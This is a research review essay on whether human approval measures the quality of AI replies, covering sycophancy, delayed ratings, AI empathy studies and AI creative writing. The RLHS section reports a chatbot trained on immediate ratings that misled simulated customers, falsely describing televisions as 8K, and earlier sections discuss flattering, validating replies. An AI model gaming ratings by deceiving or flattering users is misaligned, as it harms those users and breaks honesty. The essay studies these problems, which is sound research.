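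Effects measured minutes after a conversation may also fade. The woman might feel wholly in the right at eleven at night and ring her sister the next day anyway. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions and didn't check whether people later made up. The three-week experiment gives this reply some support, since most measures, including well-being, hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect can matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is true if the effect is real, but a difference of 0.19 points on an exploratory measure is weak evidence about a population.

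### Adults who want comfort

The authority claim offers a different defence, which is that adults may choose comfort over correction. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about flattering or agreeable replies and about 9.5% was negative. These estimates rely on keyword lists and on people who chose to post, so they don't represent users in general.

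The favourable comments came especially from people who described trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. When one commenter worried that a woman who used ChatGPT as a therapist during her divorce had never been challenged, another replied that this seemed to be exactly what she needed. Someone else cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should offer clients unconditional positive regard. Sharma and colleagues cite Rogers for the opposite purpose, pointing to his aim of helping people sense and act on their own values. A chatbot can frustrate that aim by making people's judgements for them.

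Noshin and colleagues also found users who had changed their minds about ChatGPT's replies. One had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it, but then realised that the praise was routine, lost all motivation and gave up the project. This user came to disapprove of the replies on reflection, without applying an outsider's standard.

The defence works best for people who know what they are choosing. When people tried three chatbots in a row, many seemed to know this, since they chose the agreeable one because it made them feel understood and not for its advice. But Cheng and colleagues, whose participants met only one chatbot, found that people frequently called an affirming one "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who mistakes agreement for an impartial opinion hasn't chosen comfort over criticism, because she thinks she received both. Seeing a less agreeable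 reply alongside it might correct the mistake, which is one advantage of Arena's side-by-side format over a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat.

### Asking the same person again

Both sides could accept asking the same person to judge the advice again some weeks later, as OpenAI could have done after its trial of the GPT-4o update. This would still measure her own approval, not a researcher's idea of a good life, but by then she would have seen what the advice led to.

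Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used shopping to explain why the timing of ratings matters. When a customer rates a conversation as soon as it ends, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her prediction. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for making her too optimistic. If she rates the conversation after the product arrives, raising her hopes no longer improves the rating.

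Liang and colleagues tested a shopping chatbot with a language model playing the customers. The chatbot was given the features and prices of three products, which the customer had to ask about. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who needed an 8K television and paid $2,500 when a suitable one cost $2,000 would score 0.8. When they trained a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the customers' average score fell below zero. In one example, it wrongly described two televisions as having 8K screens. When they trained it on ratings made after a simulated purchase, both measures rose. They report that in an online study, people also made better purchases and were more satisfied with the second method.

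People who equate quality with approval can accept that experiment, because the customer set the requirement and gave both ratings. But shopping is an easy case. The customer will find out whether the television has an 8K screen, whereas the woman with the sister may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, on six scales including usefulness, accuracy and trust. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Over two weeks, it captured 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups from eight people. Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, and participants explained that they had checked other sources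 or reconsidered their options.

The result is too weak to show that later ratings are generally lower. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045. If the researchers tested all six scales separately and no rating had really changed, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about one in four. The 71 follow-ups came from only eight people, and an event that the extension detects may have nothing to do with the advice. The participants also rated whatever their chatbot had told them, so the study can't show whether ratings of flattering advice fall more over time than ratings of candid advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the study as a trial of the method.

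Nobody seems to have run a larger experiment in which researchers assign advice at random and ask people about it immediately and again several weeks later. They could recruit people in the middle of a real quarrel, show each of them a soothing reply and a probing one, and ask which they prefer. Each person would then continue the conversation with either a soothing or a probing chatbot, chosen at random. Three weeks later, they would reread both replies, choose again and report what had happened.

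Some people would change their votes without having learned anything. If 64 of 100 people first chose the soothing reply and one in ten later switched at random, about six would switch away from it and four would switch to it, so its share would fall to about 61. The researchers could estimate this drift by asking some participants to vote again before they had any further contact with the other person. A fall to 45 among the rest would then be good evidence that experience had changed people's minds.

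Even that verdict could mislead. If the soothing reply convinces the woman that her sister overreacted, she may never ring her or hear about the uncle, and so stay content with the reply. The researchers could reduce this problem by also asking the sister for her account and, if both women agreed, showing it to the woman before she votes again. Bad luck can distort the verdict the other way, since someone whose sister stops speaking to her may blame advice that was sensible when she got it. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups would help, because bad luck should be about equally common in both.

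Researchers should also use the later vote to judge only the advice, and the first vote to judge the comfort, because the woman may have forgotten the comfort after three weeks.

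## Whether empathy is a matter of being felt as empathic

The woman who joked about her sister's job is the best judge of whether a reply comforted her that night. Researchers who study emotional support usually ask instead whether a reply was empathic. The psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Davis and his coauthors warn against the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two things as one because they share a name.

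### Three things called empathy

Someone who calls a reply empathic may be describing the helper, the wording or the recipient.

| What "empathic" describes | In the case of the sister | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| The helper's state | The helper feels sorry for the woman and wants things to go well for her | See whether the helper acts on that concern when it costs something |
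| The wording of the reply | The reply names her hurt and asks how things looked to her sister | Have trained readers mark such passages |
| The recipient's experience | The woman feels that somebody has understood her | Ask her |

Psychological definitions of empathy mostly concern the helper. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person's welfare and being ready to act on it). According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the standard in health care is usually lower, requiring only that the helper understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding, which an AI system could plausibly do.

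Approval can't be what makes a helper caring. A fraudster who feels nothing can win a widow's trust with a beautiful letter, while her devoted brother sends two stiff lines. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) point out in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. Approval doesn't determine what a reply says either, since a reader can check whether it asks about the person's sister without knowing if anybody liked it.

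Approval could be the thing being measured only if a study is measuring the recipient's experience, because someone who says she feels understood can hardly be wrong about the feeling. Even then, researchers have to ask about that feeling specifically, since she may prefer a reply for its advice. She can also feel understood by someone who hasn't understood her. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that his students had rated the accuracy of their personality sketches at about 4.3 out of 5, although he had given them all the same sketch.

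The most common kind of experiment asks third-party raters, rather than the recipient, to rate replies to a stranger's problem. These raters judge the wording or guess how the recipient would feel.

### Whether a machine can offer empathy

The psychologist Anat Perry argued against machine empathy in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Tagesson and Stenseke quote her two reasons. First, people who learn that an AI wrote the words can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. Second, human empathy takes time and emotional effort, so offering it shows that the recipient matters, whereas an AI's reply takes no such effort and so doesn't show this.

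Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argued that simulating empathy with AI in health care is impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve human empathy, according to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021). *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests that what empathic AI requires depends on the setting. A patient may need an AI care assistant only to help, but some researchers argue that in psychotherapy or long-term treatment for a chronic illness, she must perceive that the carer truly wants her to be well.

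Perry's reasons depend on what the recipient knows and believes, so Tagesson and Stenseke reply that beliefs can change. They cite an experiment in which people found an AI more empathic after researchers led them to believe that it had caring motives. They also imagine an AI tuned to one person, which would treat that person as more important than anyone else. It might well make its user feel special, but it would still lack the sacrifice that Perry thinks makes human empathy meaningful.

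Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, set aside whether AI empathy is real and ask when its expressions help people. They use the phrase "expressions of empathy" to avoid taking sides. They argue that an AI doesn't tire of listening or care less about strangers, and that people often tell a machine things they would hide from a person who might judge them. People can also feel cared for by something they know to be a simulation, much as they become attached to a character on television. The first two claims rest largely on the researchers' own trials with ChatGPT, so they are less well supported than the rest.

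Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest and manipulative to offer machine empathy to people who don't know its source. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find their friends' sympathy inadequate, and that a chatbot may validate selfish or harmful behaviour. They also think that onlookers' ratings are not enough, and that it matters more whether recipients feel understood and cared for. Their test is therefore the approval of recipients who know who is replying.

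### How AI replies score

Inzlicht and Perry later wrote a review with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), which found that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. A companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pooled the experiments on both questions. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that all 19 of the meta-analysis's effect sizes for authorship favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random AI-written reply would score higher than a random human-written one about 65% of the time.

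In one of the best-known experiments, Ayers and colleagues (2023) collected patients' questions and doctors' answers from a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Medical professionals who didn't know which answer was which preferred the AI's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated it more empathic, but the patients weren't asked.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used onlookers. Across four experiments with 556 participants, they rated AI replies as more compassionate than selected human replies. The AI kept its advantage in an experiment where the human writers were trained crisis responders, and in others where the researchers disclosed who had written each reply. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) instead asked recipients. People described a difficult situation of their own,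 and felt more heard and better understood when an AI had written the reply.

So the AI advantage isn't limited to onlookers. But the evidence for it comes largely from comparisons with short written replies by strangers, and most people in trouble would turn to someone they know.

### What the replies have in common

Gueorguieva and colleagues measured the wording itself. They listed ten "tactics" that a reader can identify in a text, such as restating what the person said, validating a feeling, giving advice, asking a question or sharing a similar experience. They marked each tactic wherever it appeared, turning every reply into a sequence of codes, and searched for a pattern that many sequences shared.

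The pattern they found usually opens by restating the person's situation and saying that their feelings make sense, sometimes after an expression of sympathy. Then it gives advice or information, adds encouragement or reassurance, and may repeat both. In the first set of replies, written to 101 Reddit posts, the pattern matched 83% to 90% of replies from three AI models and 40.3% of replies from people with a psychology background. In a second set, with newer models and 1,000 posts, it matched 60% to 83% of AI replies and 6.4% of human ones. Where it matched an AI reply, it covered 81% to 92% of the text.

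The template is flexible, because each block can be any length and contain several tactics in any order. But it doesn't include questions, offers of help or stories about the writer, so a reply that opens with the writer's own divorce can't match it. This accounts for some of the gap in the second set, where 68.2% of the human replies, all top-rated Reddit comments, included a personal experience. None of the AI replies in the first set included one.

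The models also rarely asked questions. At most 11% of their replies in the first set contained one, so they would seldom write the reply that asks the woman how things looked to her sister. Their empathy ratings were still higher, averaging between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for people.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models do well because they have learned a formula people like. The psychologist Mark Thornton similarly suggests that a model trained on countless human attempts at comfort produces something like their average, without the clumsiness of individual attempts. He compares this to averaging many guesses of a cow's weight. Researchers could test whether the formula causes the high ratings by removing one tactic at a time from the same replies and seeing whether the ratings fall.

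Following a formula doesn't make a reply unempathic, since most condolence letters follow one too. But a rating of a single reply can't show whether people would still like the formula after reading it many times.

### The same words under another name

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the label on replies written by AI. In nine experiments, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. Some were told that it came from an AI, and others that a person had written it. Replies labelled as human seemed more empathic and supportive than those labelled as AI, and left people feeling better. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI.

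In one experiment, the researchers had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but rated the replies about feeling and care higher when they thought a person had written them. This fits Perry's view, since people may accept that a machine has understood a description of their trouble and still doubt that it feels sympathy.

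*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that the source matters because people use human empathy to judge how close a relationship is and how much commitment to expect from it. A widow who receives a letter from a neighbour learns that she may be able to call on the neighbour next month. If she finds out that an AI wrote it, she learns less, although the words are the same.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found much weaker label effects among onlookers. In its first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 when labelled human-written and 3.91 when labelled AI-written. None of the label effects was significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. But both kinds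 of text averaged lowest under the AI label on all four measures, so there was probably a small penalty.

Onlookers may care less about the source because nobody was speaking to them. They may also have been judging only the wording. GPT-4's advice scored 3.23 out of 5 on whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations, even among people who believed that an AI had written it. They probably did not all believe that the AI had such experiences, so some may have rated only the wording.

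### What blinding leaves out

Label effects are a problem for anyone who equates approval with quality. If the woman approves of a soothing reply more when she thinks a volunteer wrote it, then either the label made the reply better or her approval is partly mistaken.

The first option is less strange than it sounds. A birthday card from a mother is a better present than an identical card from a dentist's booking system, because the recipient values it partly for who sent it. But in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, no person had written the reply. If this option is right, a company could improve its chatbot's replies by pretending that people write them. A defender could accept this and say that the replies would really comfort people more, and that the deception is what makes it wrong.

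The other option is to treat the label's effect as a bias, so that a reply's quality depends only on its words. The defender then admits that people can misjudge a reply that comforted them, and needs a reason why they can't also misjudge flattery.

Whether the label is a confound depends on which kind of empathy a researcher wants to measure. If the researcher is measuring empathy in the wording, the label is a confound. If the researcher is measuring the helper's state, the label gives raters relevant information, and blind ratings are wrong because raters credit the AI with concern that, on Perry's account, it doesn't have. If the researcher is measuring the recipient's experience, the label is one of the causes of that experience, and hiding it means measuring an experience that users don't ordinarily have.

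Blinding therefore removes the effect of who is speaking by design, much as style control removes the effect of style with a formula. This matters less on Arena, where visitors know that both answers come from AI models but not which ones. Even there, a blind vote leaves out something people value. Many users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o cited their trust in it or a continuing relationship with it, which they couldn't have had with an unnamed model.

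People who think approval counts only under the right conditions face a conflict between two of those conditions. An informed judge should know who wrote the reply, but an unprejudiced one perhaps shouldn't let that affect her. Hume told critics to set aside any friendship or enmity towards an author when judging a work addressed to the public. That seems right for a published poem, but a condolence letter is addressed to one person, whose friendship with the writer is part of the reason for sending it.

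### Choosing a person, rating the machine higher

Researchers have usually assigned people a reply, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let them choose whether it came from a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on seven-point scales. In the last experiment, people described events from their own lives, chose a source for each, and about eight hours later began receiving replies written for them.

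In every experiment except the first, the researchers separated ratings of the reply ("The response was empathetic") from ratings of the reader's reaction ("makes me feel cared for"), which they called feeling heard.

| Experiment | Human replies came from | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined scale) | – |
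| 2 (196 people) | Student assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 (195 people) | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 (148 people, own experiences) | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People chose a human more often than an AI in every experiment, yet they rated AI replies higher for both the wording and their own reaction. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when its replies were compared with those of selected human writers. In the supplementary results, AI replies had no consistent advantage over good human replies in how authentic the replies felt or how connected readers felt to the writer.

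The two results are compatible, though Wenger and colleagues call them a paradox. Participants chose a sender before seeing any message, and rated the message after reading it. Someone can prefer to hear from a person and still find that person's message short and dull. Participants' choices may also reflect something the rating questions didn't cover, such as wanting another person to know what happened to them.

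Both results are still forms of approval from the same people, but their choices favor human empathy and their ratings favor the AI's. A researcher who equates approval with quality therefore has to say which one counts. Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that they would wait a substantial time for it. Choosing a person despite the wait is stronger evidence of wanting one than ticking a box, but it shows whom people want a reply from and is little evidence of how good the reply was.

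The experiments also tested Perry's argument about effort. People who thought a reply had taken more effort rated it as more empathic, as she would expect, and in two experiments the link was significantly stronger for human replies. But they thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. If so, participants credited the AI with the kind of sacrifice that Perry says it can't make.

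Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen. They therefore rated the AI only when they wanted to hear from an AI, and they might have rated the same replies lower when they wanted to hear from a person.

### When people don't get the source they chose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person a partner, told them which kind it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people.

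People who chose the AI and got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than people who chose the AI but got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more and were more satisfied. People who chose a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than either group that got a human, but they didn't rate their partner's empathy significantly higher. Among people who talked to a human, it made no detectable difference whether they had asked for one.

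Shi and colleagues had another language model score the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ between conversations with people who had wanted an AI and those with people who hadn't. If that scoring is sound, equally empathic wording gave people different experiences, so neither measure can replace the other.

The researchers randomised which partner people got, but not which partner they preferred. People who prefer to confide in an AI may differ from people who don't, and would perhaps like its replies more even if nobody had asked them to choose. The result therefore shows that the AI's advantage is concentrated in people who want an AI, but not that getting the partner they chose causes it. Either way, an average over all recipients hides the disagreement between the two groups.

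In these experiments, unlike those of Wenger and colleagues, most people (63% to 76%) chose the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people fear judgement more when talking with a stranger than when receiving a single reply. Before the chat, participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI but also more judgemental, and both expectations helped predict their choice.

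After the chat, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human for a future emotional experience. An AI was the choice of 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI and 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with an AI leads people to choose it again. But the group sizes imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI at the start, so most of the gap comes from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. They had found the human listener much less judgemental than they expected, but not more supportive.

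Ratings and choices differed here too. People who had wanted an AI rated the human conversations lower than the AI conversations, yet the human conversations made them more willing to confide in a human. Longer contact with an AI can have the opposite effect. In a 28-day experiment with 981 people, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

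Someone who trusts only informed approval will want judges who have experienced both. These results suggest that how much of each the judges experienced, and in what order, would affect their verdict.

### A study that could separate the readings

Comparing an AI's reply with a person's can't show how much the sender matters, because the words differ too. Researchers can instead show people the same reply under different labels, but this requires deceiving them about whether a person cared. A better experiment would compare the same words sent by an AI and by a person who means them.

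Suppose researchers recruit people who are going through real trouble, ask what kind of helper they would like, and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. In the first, a chatbot replies. In the second, a volunteer reads the person's account and writes a reply. In the third, a volunteer reads the account and the chatbot's draft, and sends the draft unchanged only if it expresses what she wants to say. Everyone is told how their reply was produced. To keep the comparison fair, volunteers also review the drafts for the chatbot group, without the recipients knowing, and the researchers drop rejected drafts from both groups.

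The recipients would rate how well understood and how comforted the reply made them feel. As with advice about quarrels, the researchers would need to follow up some weeks later to ask which kind of helper people would choose next time and what had happened since. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* similarly calls for health care research on what happens to patients, not just on whether replies sound empathic to raters.

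If people felt more understood when a volunteer had sent the chatbot's words, the sender would be part of what recipients value, and a blind comparison would miss it. If they felt equally understood either way, the penalty for AI in earlier experiments would look more like a reaction to the label. The volunteers' own letters might also do better than the chatbot's words, even if the letters were clumsier. That would suggest that people value the effort of finding something to say, and the lower ratings for suspected AI help are already weak evidence of this.

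The design would also show whether ratings, later choices and outcomes favour the same helper. If all three favoured the chatbot, including among people who had asked for a human, Inzlicht and colleagues would have a strong case. Montemayor and colleagues could still object, because their moral claim is about what patients deserve, and a patient may deserve a person even if they are happy with a chatbot.

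## Whose approval counts for writing, and over how many texts

A poem or short story, unlike a condolence letter, is for anyone who cares to read it, and readers often disagree. The claim that quality is approval sounds most natural here, but turning approval into a score requires deciding which readers to ask and how many stories each should read before voting.

### AI poems against famous poets

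Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had 696 people with no special training rate poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They used five lesser-known poems by each poet and the first five poems ChatGPT wrote in that poet's style. Each person rated five human and five AI poems on scales from 1 to 7. The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. The AI poems also scored higher for beauty and rhythm, but not detectably higher for originality.

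In a companion experiment, 1,634 people guessed who had written each poem and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Nine in ten read poetry a few times a year at most. When they explained their guesses, they complained 144 times that a real poem didn't make sense, but only 29 times about an AI poem. One of the real poems, by T. S. Eliot, compares the readers of a Boston newspaper to a field of corn, whereas the AI poems rarely used complicated metaphors and had obvious subjects. Porter and Machery concluded that people preferred the poems they could follow and, because they expected to like human poetry more, took their liking as a sign that a person had written the poem.

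The preference extends beyond poetry and one old model. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* describes a 2026 study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, who compared three stories from literary journals with three by a later version of ChatGPT. Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing but, as with empathic replies, gave higher ratings to anything labelled as human.

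Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, read all fifty AI poems and found them dreadful. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis 2024), he reports that they contain hardly a single original thought, metaphor or phrase. He considers it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than the AI's imitation, because one could measure how much richer and more sophisticated it is. Yet he accepts Porter and Machery's explanation, and thinks that preferring the cheery, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable". He also notes that the chosen poets mostly weren't writing for a mass audience, and that Longfellow or Kipling might have done better. The ratings experiment used only ten poems, so the choice could matter a good deal.

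### Trained writers and general readers

A larger experiment showed the same texts to both experts and general readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors and had each copy write an excerpt.

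The writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not see their own excerpts. In some pairs the judges chose the better-written excerpt, and in others the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for models that had only instructions are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

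| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

On quality, the two groups disagreed about the first set of AI excerpts and agreed about the second. The trained writers judged blind, so they can't have rejected the first set merely because a machine wrote it. Something in the prose put them off, and training on the authors' books seems to have removed it. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the first set and 3% of the second, and the trained writers disliked the excerpts it rated most AI-like. Clichés were part of what put them off, but probably a small part, since cliché density explained about 16% of that link.

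General readers also liked the AI excerpts more after the extra training. If they had voted for the first set because they enjoyed its clichés, the second set should have lost votes, so the two groups' tastes overlap more than the first column suggests. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the second covers fewer authors and only one model.

The trained writers' change of mind counts against the view that expert approval would always favour human work, but the finding is narrower than it looks. The human competitors were younger writers paid $75 an excerpt to imitate Han Kang and Atwood, not those authors themselves. A 450-word excerpt also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. FlowingData (2026) made a similar point about a *New York Times* quiz in which, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared short passages and 54% preferred the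 AI's.

### Whether trained readers see more

When experts and general readers disagree, the experts may notice things that general readers miss, or they may have different tastes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons that the same trained writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly praised flow and clarity, or said that an excerpt was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the meaning. The writers gave more detailed reasons, but training in creative writing also teaches people to do that.

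Experts who see more should at least agree with each other. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about quality, the trained writers agreed moderately on the first set of excerpts, with a kappa of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa rose to 0.67 on the second set, although the AI prose had become harder to spot. General readers' kappas were only 0.08 and 0.12. Experts don't always agree that much. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from an earlier study in which experts judged 48 stories against a list of pass-or-fail tests. Their kappa was 0.66 for theme, 0.44 for voice and 0.27 for coherence.

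Readers' agreement also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI stories, chosen to be close in quality. Their agreement was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. An earlier study found agreement of about 0.72 using the same criteria on stories of very uneven quality. Readers can agree that a competent story is better than an incoherent one but disagree about which of two competent stories is better.

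Strong agreement among experts doesn't settle whose approval should count, because experts with similar schooling may have learned the same preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the critic Mark McGurl on how American writing programmes changed their advice, from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Graduates from each period might agree among themselves but disagree with graduates from the other.

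Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. They took five existing collections of ratings by 101 people, measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and emotional variation, and identified which features best predicted each reader's preferences. Readers fell into two groups. One, mainly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed. But each collection had only one kind of reader. Critics had rated stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI stories, for example, while business students had rated film synopses by amateurs and a small AI model. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what they had read.

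A better test would be to see who changes their mind. A researcher could show general readers and trained writers each other's reasons, then have everyone reread the excerpts and vote again. If the general readers moved towards the writers and the writers stayed put, the writers would probably have noticed something that others could recognise once someone pointed it out. If neither group moved, or both moved equally, a difference in taste would be the better explanation. The researcher would also need a group that received equally confident but irrelevant reasons, because people may defer to anyone who sounds like a critic.

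Nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI writing, and the older evidence on careful reading isn't encouraging. In the 1920s, the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the authors' names and asked for written comments. They had a week, and most read each poem several times. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the results, in which many students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. One called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. Rereading alone didn't lead these students to agree with the critics' ranking. Familiarity with AI does seem to help people detect its writing, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, but detecting AI writing is a different skill from judging its quality.

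Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had preferred some AI excerpts. Many no longer trusted their own judgement, and some decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. A writer who changes her verdict for that reason has decided, like the recipient of a condolence letter, that it matters who wrote the text, but she hasn't found a flaw in the prose.

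The *New York Times* quiz confused which passage readers preferred with which was better, two questions that a preference test has to keep separate. The newspaper asked readers for their preference, then graded their answers. According to *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it told people who had chosen human passages that they were either "sharply attuned to the qualities that make for great writing" or lucky guessers, and told people who had chosen AI passages that this didn't mean AI was better. The editors may be right about the passages, but if they had already decided which were better, the readers' votes couldn't have shown that they were wrong.

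### Why each of ten similar stories can win

Everyone in these experiments, expert or not, voted on one text or one pair at a time. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, looked at stories both individually and as a group. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that AI was involved.

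In Doshi and Hauser's study, stories by writers who could ask an AI for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers. Readers also found them better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-aided stories were closer in content to their group's average than the unaided stories were to theirs. This increase in similarity was small, about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories. The readers were right to call individual stories novel, but each of them read only six, so they could hardly notice that the whole collection had become less varied.

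An invented example with a larger effect shows why pairwise votes don't detect this. Suppose ten people each ask two chatbots for a story about a stranger who arrives in a village. Chatbot A gives all ten nearly the same story, in which an old lighthouse keeper called Elias takes the stranger in and forgives his brother. Chatbot B writes ten quite different stories. On a first reading, people would give A's story 7 out of 10 and each of B's stories 6, so A wins all ten comparisons.

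Now suppose one person reads several stories by each chatbot, and every repetition of the Elias story is worth a point less to her, until it's worth nothing.

| Stories read from each chatbot | Total enjoyment from A | Total enjoyment from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 |

From the fourth story on, she is better off with B. Collecting more ordinary votes won't reveal this, because each voter reads the Elias story for the first time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each chatbot one score and has no term for what the voter has read before. A reward model that scores one story at a time has the same limitation. Training a chatbot on its scores would favor the Elias story every time, unless something else in the training rewarded variety.

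### How alike AI stories are

The lighthouse keeper example comes from real data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) analyzes 20,000 stories by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so the researchers could check the words' source. Only about 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the words, too few to explain how often the models used them. Shared words don't prove that the plots were the same, but other studies have looked at plots.

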